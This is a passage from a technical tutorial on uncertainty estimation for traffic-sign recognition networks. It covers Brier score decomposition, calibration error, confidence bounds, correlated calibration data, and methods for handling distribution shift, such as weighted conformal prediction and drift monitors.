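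Variance depends only on how often the network fails, so no uncertainty method can change it. Resolution is high when the groups have very different failure rates. Unreliability measures the same gaps as the calibration error, but squares them.

The formula follows from the average squared difference within one group, which is $(u_k - f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$. Averaged over all groups, the first term is the unreliability and the second is the variance of outcomes within groups. This within-group variance equals the total variance minus the between-group variance, which is the resolution. This step follows from the law of total variance, as in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026).

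For the sign camera, the variance is $0.08 \times 0.92 = 0.0736$. The resolution is $0.8 \times 0.01^2 + 0.2 \times 0.04^2 = 0.0004$, and the unreliability is $0.8 \times 0.04^2 + 0.2 \times 0.16^2 = 0.0064$. Together they give $0.0736 - 0.0004 + 0.0064 = 0.0796$, as before.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a shorter way to calculate the same numbers. Replacing each estimate with the failure rate of its group, here 9% and 4%, lowers the Brier score from 0.0796 to 0.0732. That improvement of 0.0064 is the unreliability. The corrected estimates score 0.0004 better than a constant estimate of 8%, and this difference is the resolution.

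This route also works with other corrections. Isotonic regression corrects every estimate to 8%, which gives a resolution of 0 and an unreliability of 0.0060. According to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), the two versions agree if the groups are the distinct forecast values and the observed rate never falls as the forecast rises, but this camera's observed rate sometimes does fall.

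Unreliability is the sum of overconfidence and underconfidence. Overconfidence is the part from groups whose stated uncertainty is below the observed failure rate, and underconfidence is the rest. Of the camera's unreliability of 0.0064, 0.0013 is overconfidence and 0.0051 is underconfidence. The overconfidence is smaller, but it is the dangerous error for a car. It comes from the 800 images on which the camera fails almost twice as often as stated.

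### Why a sound bound looks miscalibrated

Suppose the network misreads 0.2% of the signs in one leaf of an uncertainty wrapper, and the leaf's bound is 0.69%, based on 1,000 error-free calibration images. The bound is correct because the true failure rate is below it, but the leaf still has a calibration error of 0.49 percentage points, all of which counts as underconfidence. If the true rate were 1.18%, the bound would be wrong, but the calibration error and the unreliability would not change.

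The table compares four sets of estimates for 1,000 images with 80 failures. The fourth set adds a safety margin to the third. Its values of 8% and 30% are roughly the 99.9% confidence upper bounds for 40 failures in 800 calibration images and 40 failures in 200.

| Stated uncertainty | Failures in each group | ECE (percentage points) | Brier score | Resolution | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
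| 5% for 800 images, 20% for 200 | 72 and 8 | 6.4 | 0.0796 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 |
| 8% for all | 80 | 0 | 0.0736 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% for 800 images, 20% for 200 | 40 and 40 | 0 | 0.0700 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| 8% for 800 images, 30% for 200 | 40 and 40 | 4.4 | 0.0727 | 0.0036 | 0 |

The safeguarded estimates in the last row score much worse on calibration error than the useless constant, and not much better than the misleading estimates in the first row. However, they score as well as the calibrated estimates on overconfidence. Engineers who choose between methods by calibration error alone would therefore tend to remove the safety margin.

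For this reason, Groß and colleagues report overconfidence separately. Their basic wrapper for traffic signs had an unreliability of 0.00094, of which overconfidence made up 0.000007, or less than 1%. Almost all the apparent miscalibration was safety margin. The overconfidence figure is an average, and it would be the same whether the estimates were about 0.26 percentage points too low on every image or 2.6 points too low on one image in a hundred.

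Groß and colleagues also warn against using the Brier score alone, because a highly overconfident method scored better than a cautious one on image sequences.

Low overconfidence is not enough either. A wrapper that states 100% uncertainty for every image is never overconfident, but its resolution is zero and the car could never act on a sign. Engineers therefore need to measure both overconfidence and resolution. Groß and colleagues account for resolution through "unspecificity", which is variance minus resolution. It is the Brier score that would remain if each group's estimate were exactly right.

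Collecting more calibration data reduces the underconfidence and keeps the guarantee. For the leaf with a failure rate of 0.2%, 20 failures in 10,000 images would give a bound of about 0.38% at 99.9% confidence, instead of 0.69%.

### Testing whether a bound is too low

Suppose engineers check the bound of 0.69% on 500 new images from the same leaf and find four failures. The observed rate of 0.8% exceeds the bound and adds a little to the measured overconfidence, but it does not refute the bound. If the true failure probability were exactly 0.69%, about 45% of such tests would produce four or more failures.

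To decide whether the excess is more than chance, engineers can use a hypothesis test. They assume that the true probability $p$ is no higher than the bound $u$, and calculate how likely the observed number of failures $k$, or a higher one, would be in the least favourable case, $p = u$:

$$P_u(S \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} u^j (1-u)^{n-j}$$

Engineers reject the bound if this probability is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%. For 500 images and a bound of 0.69%, the probability is 6.1% for seven failures and 2.4% for eight, so they reject the bound if they observe eight or more failures. This is an observed rate of at least 1.6%, more than twice the bound. Both the test and the bound require independent images from the conditions the bound is meant for.

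A bound that passes may still be wrong. If the true failure probability were 1.38%, twice the bound, the test would detect the error only about 39% of the time with 500 images, but more than 99% of the time with 5,000. A test report should give the number of test images in each leaf, because a leaf with few of them is likely to pass even if its bound is wrong.

To confirm a bound rather than just fail to refute it, engineers can compute a new Clopper-Pearson bound from the test images. Four failures in 500 images give an upper bound of about 1.8% at 95% confidence, so this test set alone cannot support the claim of 0.69%. Supporting that claim at the same confidence level would take 433 images with no failures.

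Testing many leaves raises the problem of multiple chances again. If a wrapper has 20 leaves and every true failure probability is at its bound, testing all 20 with a 5% limit produces up to one false alarm on average. Engineers can divide the limit by 20, but they then need 11 failures instead of eight to reject the bound in the example. This reduces false alarms but makes real errors harder to detect.

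The confidence level describes how often the bound would hold over many calibration sets. None of these tests checks it, but a simulation can. Engineers treat a large pool of labelled images as the entire population, so they know its failure rate exactly. They draw thousands of calibration sets from the pool with replacement, compute a bound from each and count how many bounds fall below the known failure rate. At a confidence level of 99.9%, at most one in a thousand should do so on average. The simulation can reveal an error in the program or the formula, but it cannot show whether the pool represents the images the network will encounter on the road.

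Engineers also want to know how estimates behave in rare and dangerous situations. In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) recommend test data that focus on safety-critical scenarios and on the transition to unfamiliar inputs. They also mention the expected tail loss, which measures the worst cases instead of the average. These tests serve a different purpose from the hypothesis test. If engineers test only images with stickers on the signs, a failure rate above the bound shows that the wrapper lacks a factor for stickers, but it does not refute the bound, which applies to the usual mixture of signs.

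### Errors that cancel out within a bin

Wrapper leaves and bins with stored bounds give many images the same estimate, so engineers can count the failures for each value. Continuous scores, such as softmax values and ensemble averages, rarely repeat, so engineers have to group different values to measure calibration error. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel out within a group.

Suppose a bin covers estimates from 0% to 10%. For half of its images, the estimate is 2% but the model fails 8% of the time. For the other half, the estimate is 8% but the model fails 2% of the time. The average estimate and the average failure rate are both 5%, so the measured calibration error is zero even though every estimate is off by 6 percentage points.

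Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning never overstates the calibration error when there are enough data to know each bin's averages exactly, because the size of an average gap is at most the average size of the gaps. They also showed that for any choice of bins and any continuous one-to-one scoring function on the interval from 0 to 1, there are data for which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

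Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They used Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling, to correct the scores of VGG16, a network that classified 64.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They used 20,000 images for the correction, 5,000 to set the bin boundaries and 25,000 to measure the error. The calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but was at least twice as high with more bins. Some of the low calibration errors reported in the literature on temperature scaling may therefore be underestimates.

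Using more bins can reveal errors that too few would hide, but each bin then contains fewer images, so chance affects its observed failure rate more. Suppose a perfectly calibrated camera has a failure rate of 8% in each of ten bins, and each bin contains 100 test images. The observed rates will differ from 8% by about 2 percentage points on average, so the measured calibration error will be about 2 points instead of zero.

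*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that, without assumptions, no method can reliably measure the calibration error of continuous scores, however much data there is. It also shows that the error from chance disappears in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of images. Accurate networks add a difficulty, because bins can become extremely narrow when most scores are close to 0 or 1 (*Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes*, 2025).

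Researchers have proposed several ways around the choice of bins:

- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method by Roelofs and colleagues that increases the number of bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.
- *V-ECE* (2026) fits a function that predicts the true probability from the score. For the ordinary calibration error, this function only has to be right about whether each stated probability is too high or too low. Mistakes about the direction matter most where the scores are badly miscalibrated.
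- Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, criticise the binned error as numerically unstable and use the smooth calibration error. It gives each image a weight between −1 and 1 that may change only gradually with the score, and takes the largest average weighted gap between outcome and score that any such weighting produces. Moving a score slightly across a boundary therefore cannot change the result abruptly.

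Kumar and colleagues' solution changes the estimates instead of the measurement. Their method fits a smooth correction to the scores, then replaces each corrected score with the average of its bin. Because the method outputs only a limited number of values, engineers can measure its calibration error. On ImageNet with 100 bins, this error was one fifth that of ordinary histogram binning. Each estimate is still an average without a safety margin, so engineers who want a bound must also count the failures in each bin.

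### When every estimate is unique

Murphy's decomposition fails in a different way for continuous estimates. If no two test images have the same estimate, each image forms its own group, and its "failure rate" is simply its outcome, $f_i = y_i$. Then

$$\text{unreliability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i - y_i)^2 = \text{bs}$$

$$\text{resolution} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - \bar f)^2 = \bar f(1-\bar f) = \text{variance}$$

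Whatever the quality of the method, the whole Brier score counts as unreliability and the resolution is perfect, even for a random number generator.

The split into overconfidence and underconfidence also becomes meaningless. Every misread image counts as overconfident because its estimate was below 100%, and every other image counts as underconfident because its estimate was above 0%. Suppose each sign has a failure probability of 8%, and a method's estimates differ from 8% only in the sixth decimal place. The method is almost perfectly calibrated, but the ungrouped decomposition gives it an unreliability of 0.0736, of which 0.068 counts as overconfidence.

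This matters when researchers compare a decision tree, which has a limited number of leaves, with a method that gives nearly every image its own value. The artefact may explain much of the overconfidence that Gerber and colleagues measured in their softened trees for pedestrian detection.

Engineers can avoid the problem by binning the estimates first, but the three parts then no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe derived the two missing terms in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. One is the variance of the estimates within each bin, and the other depends on how estimates and outcomes vary together within a bin. In their example of 4,928 sea surface temperature forecasts, the three usual parts added up to as much as 25% more than the actual score when there were few bins.

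The difference can also reveal errors that cancel out. In the bin with estimates of 2% and 8%, the three parts add up to 0.0475, the score a perfectly calibrated estimate of 5% would get. The actual Brier score is higher, at 0.0502, so the individual estimates are worse than their average even though the bin's calibration error is zero.

### Wrappers and deep ensembles

In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs compared uncertainty wrappers with deep ensembles in *Could We Relieve AI/ML Models of the Responsibility of Providing Dependable Uncertainty Estimates?* The study apparently concerned traffic signs, since Groß and colleagues took the design of their sign-recognition network from it. According to Gerber and colleagues, it also examined both methods under unfavourable conditions, such as limited training data, and concluded that wrappers are especially beneficial there. Their summary gives no figures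 for this advantage and is not independent, because Jöckel and Kläs co-wrote it.

The direction of the result is plausible. The members of an ensemble share the gaps in their training data. A wrapper's bounds, however, come from the network's failures on other images, so they rise if a poorly trained network makes more mistakes. But a team with few labelled images for training may not have enough to calibrate the wrapper either.

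A comparison with a plain ensemble also mixes the effect of the safety margin, which only the wrapper has, with how well each method separates easy images from difficult ones. Engineers could put the ensemble's scores into bins and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound for each bin, as Park and colleagues did for a single network. Both methods would then have a guarantee, and the comparison would show which one separates the images better. That may not be the wrapper, because the nine factors chosen by Groß and colleagues explained little of the variation in errors.

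More recent comparisons mostly concern methods without such bounds. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compared deep ensembles with two earlier failure predictors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye, in driving tests. Each of the older methods did well on one benchmark, while ensembles did well on all of them and needed less computing time. Two years later, Gillis and Trappenberg found that some single-network methods were among the best at recognising unfamiliar inputs and needed much less computation than ensembles. These methods measure how far an input is from the training data, which is useful for a warning but does not give the probability that the output is wrong.

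Ensembles are also used for numerical predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble of ten networks for predicting how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. The ensemble's uncertainty band is the mean of the ten predictions plus or minus two standard deviations. If the errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the band would contain the true value about 95% of the time. Engineers cannot confirm this from the networks' agreement. They would have to count how often the true value falls outside the band on new simulations, and a Clopper-Pearson bound would turn that count into a guarantee.

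## What happens to the guarantee when data are correlated or conditions change?

The bounds described so far assume that the calibration images are independent of each other and that conditions in operation resemble those in the calibration set. Real driving can violate both assumptions. A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, so one dirty sign can cause thirty errors. The car may also drive in weather, places or years that the calibration set doesn't include.

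Dependence between images makes the bound too low, although it does not bias the observed failure rate. Engineers with 900 error-free images may have photographed 900 signs once each or 30 signs 30 times each. In the first case, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.76%. In the second, if the camera reads a sign's images either all correctly or all wrongly, there are only 30 independent results, and the bound is 21%.

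### Ten looks at the same sign

Repeated images also have an advantage, because later readings can correct an earlier mistake. Groß and colleagues studied this in their 2023 work using the German traffic sign benchmark, whose training part contains 1,307 series of about 30 photographs, each series taken as a car approached a sign. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. They made 28 versions of each calibration and test series, each with a different realistic combination of weather and other defects, and cut each version to ten consecutive images. Most conditions stayed the same throughout a series, but motion blur and artificial backlight could change from one image to the next.

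After each image, the system returned the sign that the network had named most often so far, using the most recent reading to break ties. The network alone misread 7.89% of the images. Voting reduced the error to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% at the tenth image. Voting makes no difference before the third image, because if the first two readings differ, the tie rule picks the newer one.

The system also needs an uncertainty estimate for the vote. Groß and colleagues compared three simple ways to combine the wrapper's estimates for the individual images. For three images with uncertainties of 10%, 5% and 20%, multiplying them gives 0.1%, taking the lowest gives 5% and taking the highest gives 20%.

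Multiplying the uncertainty estimates assumes that the errors are independent, but a steamed-up lens can spoil every image in a series. The product is also the probability that all three readings are wrong, while two wrong readings can be enough to make a vote wrong. The highest of the three estimates is not always a valid upper bound either. If each reading is wrong in 10% of cases and errors always occur in exactly two readings at once, two of the three are wrong in 15% of cases.

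### A tree that uses the whole sequence

Groß and colleagues' own solution was to grow a second decision tree for the vote. It uses the nine quality factors, such as rain and darkness, and four factors that describe the sequence:

- the share of readings that agree with the current vote
- the number of images so far
- the number of different signs that the network has named
- the sum of the certainties (one minus the uncertainty) of all readings that agree with the vote

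Engineers can interpret these factors as easily as rain or darkness. If nine out of ten readings are "limit 30" and one is "limit 80", an engineer can see why the uncertainty is low. Engineers prune the tree and bound each leaf as before, but they now count wrong votes instead of wrong single readings. The system also relies on a tracking component to detect when a new sign begins, and that component could make mistakes.

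The table shows the results on the test series. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single readings, basic wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.00094 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, basic wrapper's latest estimate | 0.0498 | 0.00112 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product of estimates | 0.0490 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
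| Vote, highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, sequence-aware tree | 0.0356 | 0.00101 | 0.0 |

Almost all of the product's unreliability was overconfidence. Choosing the lowest estimate also raised overconfidence, because it tends to select estimates that happen to be too low. Choosing the highest estimate was safe but far too cautious. The sequence-aware tree had the best Brier score and no measured overconfidence. The share of agreeing readings and the sum of certainties, two of the four sequence factors, were enough for it to achieve the same score.

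The tree gave its lowest uncertainty bound, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, for 65.9% of cases. That bound was less than half the basic wrapper's lowest bound and applied to almost twice as many cases.

### How much independent evidence supports the 0.72%?

The calibration set contained 392 × 28 × 10 = 109,760 images after shortening. If 65.9% of them also reached the leaf with the lowest uncertainty, that leaf held about 72,000 images. With no errors among them, the bound would be about 0.01%. A bound of 0.72% corresponds to about 450 failures, or an observed rate of 0.62%. The safety margin is therefore only about 0.1 percentage points, which would be correct for 72,000 independent images.

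However, these images came from at most 392 original series. Groß and colleagues do not report how strongly errors within a series depended on each other, but the most extreme case is easy to calculate. If all images from a series were either right or wrong together, the set would contain only 392 independent results. Even without a single error, they would support a bound of only

$$1 - 0.001^{1/392} \approx 1.7\%$$

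at 99.9% confidence. A bound of 0.72% would require about 960 error-free series.

Full dependence is unrealistic because the 28 versions of a series have different weather, and a sign may be hard to recognize in fog but not in sunshine. But a faded or partly hidden sign is hard to recognize in all of them. The true bound probably lies between the two extremes. Tests on 392 other series measured no overconfidence, which is encouraging, but those test images have the same kind of dependence.

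Small leaves may be affected more. The ten images in a shortened series often have the same weather, so a leaf with the minimum of 200 images may contain only 20 shortened series. If the predictions within each series are all correct or all wrong, 20 error-free series support a bound of 29%, compared with 3.4% for 200 error-free independent images.

### Bounds for clustered data

Survey statisticians have long had the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their standard correction uses the correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two cases from the same cluster, which here is a series of images. If each cluster has $m$ cases, $n$ cases are worth roughly

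$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, the effective sample size. With $\rho = 0$, all $n$ cases count in full. With $\rho = 1$, only the number of clusters matters.

For the leaf with 72,000 images, an even spread over 392 series would put about 184 in each. A correlation of only 0.1 would reduce the effective sample size to about 3,700, and the same failure rate of 0.62% would give a bound of about 1.1%. The bound is approximate because engineers have to estimate $\rho$ from the same data and the binomial formula is no longer exact.

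Engineers can get an exact bound by drawing one image at random from each series and discarding the rest. If the series are independent, so are the remaining images, and the Clopper-Pearson calculation applies unchanged. The disadvantage is that 392 series leave only 392 images.

Another exact method computes the share of failures in each series and bounds the average of these shares with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent values between 0 and 1. It uses all the images, but for 392 series at 99.9% confidence, it adds a margin of 9.4 percentage points. The cluster bootstrap gives a smaller margin by repeatedly drawing whole series with replacement and recomputing the failure rate. However, it is approximate and useless for an error-free leaf, because every resample also contains no errors.

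*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that dependence can badly damage a guarantee. It studies a monitor that tracks a forecasting model's errors and should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 true values. In a simulation with nothing wrong, the monitor raised a false alarm in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, compared with 2 or 3 when every forecast had fresh values. Keeping only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulation, for the same reason that using one image per series restores a binomial bound.

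### When operation no longer resembles calibration

A distribution shift is a difference between the data in operation and the calibration data. In a covariate shift, such as an autumn with more fog, the mix of inputs changes, but the relation between image and label does not. In a label shift, some signs become more common, but each type looks the same as before. In a concept shift, the relation between image and label changes, for instance when a country gives an existing sign a new meaning.

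Recall the bin with 900 clear and 100 foggy calibration images and a bound of 7.5%. The camera misread 1% of the clear images and 41% of the foggy ones. If fog becomes three times as common, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to

$$0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 41\% = 13\%,$$

and the bound is wrong, although the camera reads each kind of image as well as before.

A decision tree that separates fog from clear weather avoids this problem. When fog becomes more common, more images reach the fog leaf, but the bound for that leaf remains valid as long as the mix of images within the leaf stays the same. Readable factors therefore protect an uncertainty wrapper against changes in how often the conditions they describe occur, but not against changes in other conditions.

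### Rules and distances for checking the scope

Engineers can easily inspect and test fixed scope boundaries, such as a national border or the date the sign catalogue was last updated. But a rule about borders won't detect an unusual sign design at a roadworks site in Bavaria.

SafeML, which Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for differences between training and operating data that nobody specified in advance. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) describes its two phases. During design, engineers store the statistical distribution of the training data. In operation, the system collects a batch of inputs and measures how far their distribution is from the stored one. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can disregard the network's output or take some other planned action.

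One distance that SafeML can use is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. Let $F_{\text{train}}(x)$ be the share of training images for which some feature, such as brightness, is at most $x$, and let $F_{\text{op}}(x)$ be the same share in the batch. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{train}}(x) - F_{\text{op}}(x)|$$

If 20% of the training images but 65% of the latest batch are darker than a certain level, the distance is at least 0.45.

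Fraunhofer IESE tested this idea on traffic signs and photographs of people. Artificially damaged images were much further from the training data than normal test images on every distance measure the researchers used. This shows that the distances respond to such damage, but it doesn't show how often a threshold would give a false alarm.

### From a distance to an uncertainty estimate

So that a wrapper can use such distances, *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* fitted a curve that converts a batch's distance into the expected share of misread images.

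Its test network reached 99.6% validation accuracy on the German signs, but only about 64% when fog, frost and other defects damaged half of the test images. Comparing individual pixels worked poorly, so the researchers used the output of the network's last layer and reduced its 100 values to 11. They chose batches of 50 images because they could not reliably tell normal from damaged data with smaller ones. For calibration, they built batches with every proportion of correct and incorrect readings and fitted one curve for each of six distances.

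They then used the curves to reject batches in which the network would misread more than half of the images. With fog and frost, the defects used in calibration, each of the six versions missed one or two bad batches. With motion blur and defocus, each missed at most one, but between 38% and 74% of the rejected batches were acceptable. The estimates thus rarely missed a bad batch when the defects were new, but they raised many false alarms.

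At a stricter threshold, the new estimates missed 15 to 29 bad batches, while the older yes-or-no version of SafeML, with tuned thresholds, missed 100 to 104. The size of this advantage is doubtful because the paper gives the threshold as 0.6 in one place and 0.4 in another, and its counts imply different numbers of bad batches for the two methods.

Using this estimate in a wrapper raises two further problems. First, the wrapper's scope formula takes the probability that the car is outside the target application scope, but the fitted curve gives an expected failure rate. A foggy batch would raise this rate even if fog is within the scope. The wrapper's tree already accounts for fog, so the total would count some failures twice. Second, the curve has no safety margin, so the total would no longer be a bound at a stated confidence level.

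Batches also bring back the problem of dependence. Fifty consecutive images from a car may show only two signs. They are likely to differ from a varied training set even under normal conditions, so a detector that treats them as 50 independent images could wrongly reject them.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct for the change and keep the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration case a weight $w(x)$, the probability of input $x$ in operation divided by its probability in calibration. If fog has risen from 10% to 30% of images, each foggy image has a weight of 3 and each clear one $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$.

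Ordinary conformal prediction gives all calibration scores the same influence on the threshold. The weighted version gives calibration case $i$ a share of

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new input. The new input has a share too, which the method assigns to an infinitely high score because the true score is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach the target, such as 90%.

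The method behaves sensibly under conditions that are rare in the calibration data. If only 4 of 1,000 calibration images show snow, but half of the images in operation do, each snowy image has a weight of 125. A new snowy image then has $125/1{,}125$, or 11%, of the total weight. The calibration scores account for only 89%, which is below the 90% target, so the prediction set includes every sign.

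Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method by predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements. Under an artificial shift, the average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weighting with the true weights raised it to 90.8%. Nobody knows the true weights in practice, but engineers can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled inputs in operation. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p(x)$ of coming from operation, its estimated weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$. Average coverage with these estimated weights was 91.0%.

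Coverage varied more from one calibration set to another than without a shift, because a few heavy cases dominated the threshold. For weights, the effective sample size is approximately

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

so the 1,000 images with more fog are worth about 690 equally weighted ones.

The guarantee requires that the relation between input and label stays the same, that every kind of input in operation is also possible in calibration, and that the weights are correct. Weighting an input of five measurements correctly is much easier than weighting a photograph with thousands of pixels. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this difficulty if only a simple background variable has changed. For example, if the weather has changed but foggy images look the same as before, engineers need only the frequency of fog in calibration and operation,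 which they can take from weather records.

### Bounds that allow for errors in the weights

A guarantee at a stated confidence level needs a different procedure. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses rejection sampling to draw a smaller calibration set with the right mix. The method keeps each image with probability $w(x)/b$, where $b$ is the largest weight. In the fog example, $b = 3$, so it would keep all 100 foggy images and about 233 of the 900 clear ones. The smaller set is 30% foggy, as in operation, and the Clopper-Pearson calculation applies to it.

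The same step would work for a bound on single answers, but it discards two thirds of the data. At 99.9% confidence, the bound from an error-free set would rise from 0.69% to 2.1%.

When the weights are uncertain, the method of Park and colleagues uses an interval for each weight and assumes the worst case. It assigns the highest weight in the interval to each calibration image whose prediction set misses the true label, and the lowest to every other image. If the intervals fail with probability at most $\delta_w$ and the Clopper-Pearson step with probability at most $\delta_C$, the final guarantee fails with probability at most $\delta_w + \delta_C$.

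They tested this on DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and six styles, including sketches, paintings and infographics. They calibrated on all styles and then tested on one at a time. They also tested a shift from normal ImageNet photographs to damaged ones. The sets were allowed to miss the true label in at most 10% of cases:

| Images in operation | Error without correction | Error with weighted conformal sets | Error with weight intervals | Average set size with weight intervals |
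|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% | 11.6% | 7.8% | 40 of 345 |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 53 of 345 |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 11.4% | 7.8% | 216 of 345 |
| Damaged photographs | 12.7% | 11.1% | 6.1% | 36 of 1,000 |

The weighted conformal sets may have missed the target because their weights were rough estimates. With weight intervals, the sets met the target every time. But correcting for the shift preserves the guarantee without making the network more accurate. Because the network misclassified 71% of the infographics, the sets had to contain well over half of all labels.

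The intervals depend on an assumption about how smoothly the probabilities of inputs vary. Park and colleagues leave a rigorous way of choosing that smoothness to future work, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) objects that the method lacks conditions under which the intervals are valid.

A label shift is easier to measure because the number of classes is limited. Suppose the network says "stop" for 95% of stop signs and 1% of other signs. If it says "stop" for 5.7% of unlabelled images in operation, the true share $s$ of stop signs satisfies

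$$0.95\,s + 0.01\,(1-s) = 0.057,$$

so $s$ is 5%. If stop signs made up 1% of the calibration set, each now has a weight of 5. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* computes confidence intervals for the quantities in such equations and carries them through to the weights. This works only if stop signs still look the same. If fog makes the network miss more of them, the estimated share will be wrong. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) therefore proposes a test that accumulates evidence for an assumed label shift. Engineers can stop it at any time without invalidating the result.

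### Updating the threshold during operation

All these corrections require engineers to describe the shift. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts to errors as they occur. If the latest set missed the true label, the method lowers the error probability for the next set, which makes that set larger. After a success, it raises the probability slightly:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

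Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, a miss lowers the error probability by 1.8 percentage points, and a success raises it by 0.2 points. These changes cancel out when one prediction set in ten misses.

*Green SARC* (2026), which concerns the running costs of AI systems, used this value of $\gamma$ to predict the costs of long conversations after calibrating on short ones. A fixed threshold was too cautious after this shift, covering 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%. Updating the threshold brought coverage to 90.0%. The guarantee applies only to average coverage over a long period, so a run of failures at the start of a snowstorm is still possible. The method also needs the correct answer after each prediction, which a billing system receives but a car that misreads a sign usually does not.

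### When to withdraw the guarantee

Other methods try to detect when a guarantee has stopped being valid, usually by placing bets. The monitor ranks each new case among all earlier ones by how unusual it is. If nothing has changed, the share $p$ of cases at least as unusual is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy can expect to make money. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets that unusual cases will become more common. A simple bet multiplies the money by $1.5 - p$ after each case. For a case among the most unusual 5%, the factor is at least 1.45, so 19 such cases in a row multiply the money by more than 1,000.

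If nothing has changed, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the monitor runs. Engineers can therefore check the monitor after every image without the usual correction for repeated testing. This guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, which was not true in Han and colleagues' simulation.

An ordinary betting monitor also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive at the hospital, the mix of patients changes, but no alarm is needed because predictions for this group are reliable. The monitor should raise an alarm if patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe appears that is dangerous to children.

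WATCH combines the bet with the weights from conformal prediction. When a monitor of the inputs alone detects a change, the system starts estimating weights to adapt to the new mix. If the main monitor still raises an alarm, the shift is too severe for this correction. An alarm without any change in the inputs points to a concept shift. Prinster and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on real data. After publication, they had to correct their theory, which had omitted a necessary assumption.

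The main monitor in WATCH needs true labels. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) addresses the common case in which labels arrive late or never, and monitors only the inputs. Without labels, it cannot detect a concept shift in which the images look the same as before. The paper also addresses a weakness of simple betting strategies. A gambler who bets every day during months of normal operation loses money, and then takes longer to win it back when a sensor fails. The best strategy is not to bet before a shift, but nobody knows when the shift will come.

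### Models that adapt themselves

Some systems adjust the model during operation, which makes the guarantee harder to maintain. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict from camera images whether a small racing car will stay on the track. When the images change, their system adjusts the network that judges safety, without new labels, by making its predictions more decisive. They report high accuracy and substantially fewer false positives after a shift. But an adjusted network can make different errors, so failures counted before the adjustment are not enough on their own to support a bound afterwards.

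Han and colleagues found that adaptive forecasting can also hide a lasting change from the monitor. In their experiments on real data, the model adapted so quickly that its errors soon looked normal again, while the change remained visible in the errors of the original, unchanged model. The monitor also raised at least one alarm in each of the 135 runs on data without artificial errors, so an alarm there did not show that anything harmful had happened. In the two settings that a real system could use, the adapting model predicted worse than the unchanged one in 29 of 30 comparisons.

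For a fleet of cars, a slower but safer approach is to keep the network fixed and renew the calibration set, for example by having people label a random sample of recent images every month. If the sample contained 690 different signs and the camera read all of them correctly, engineers could claim with 99.9% confidence that the failure probability was at most 1% in that month's conditions. If the 690 images instead showed 69 signs ten times each, and errors on the same sign always occurred together, the bound would rise to about 10%.

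## How does a bounded estimate enter a safety argument?

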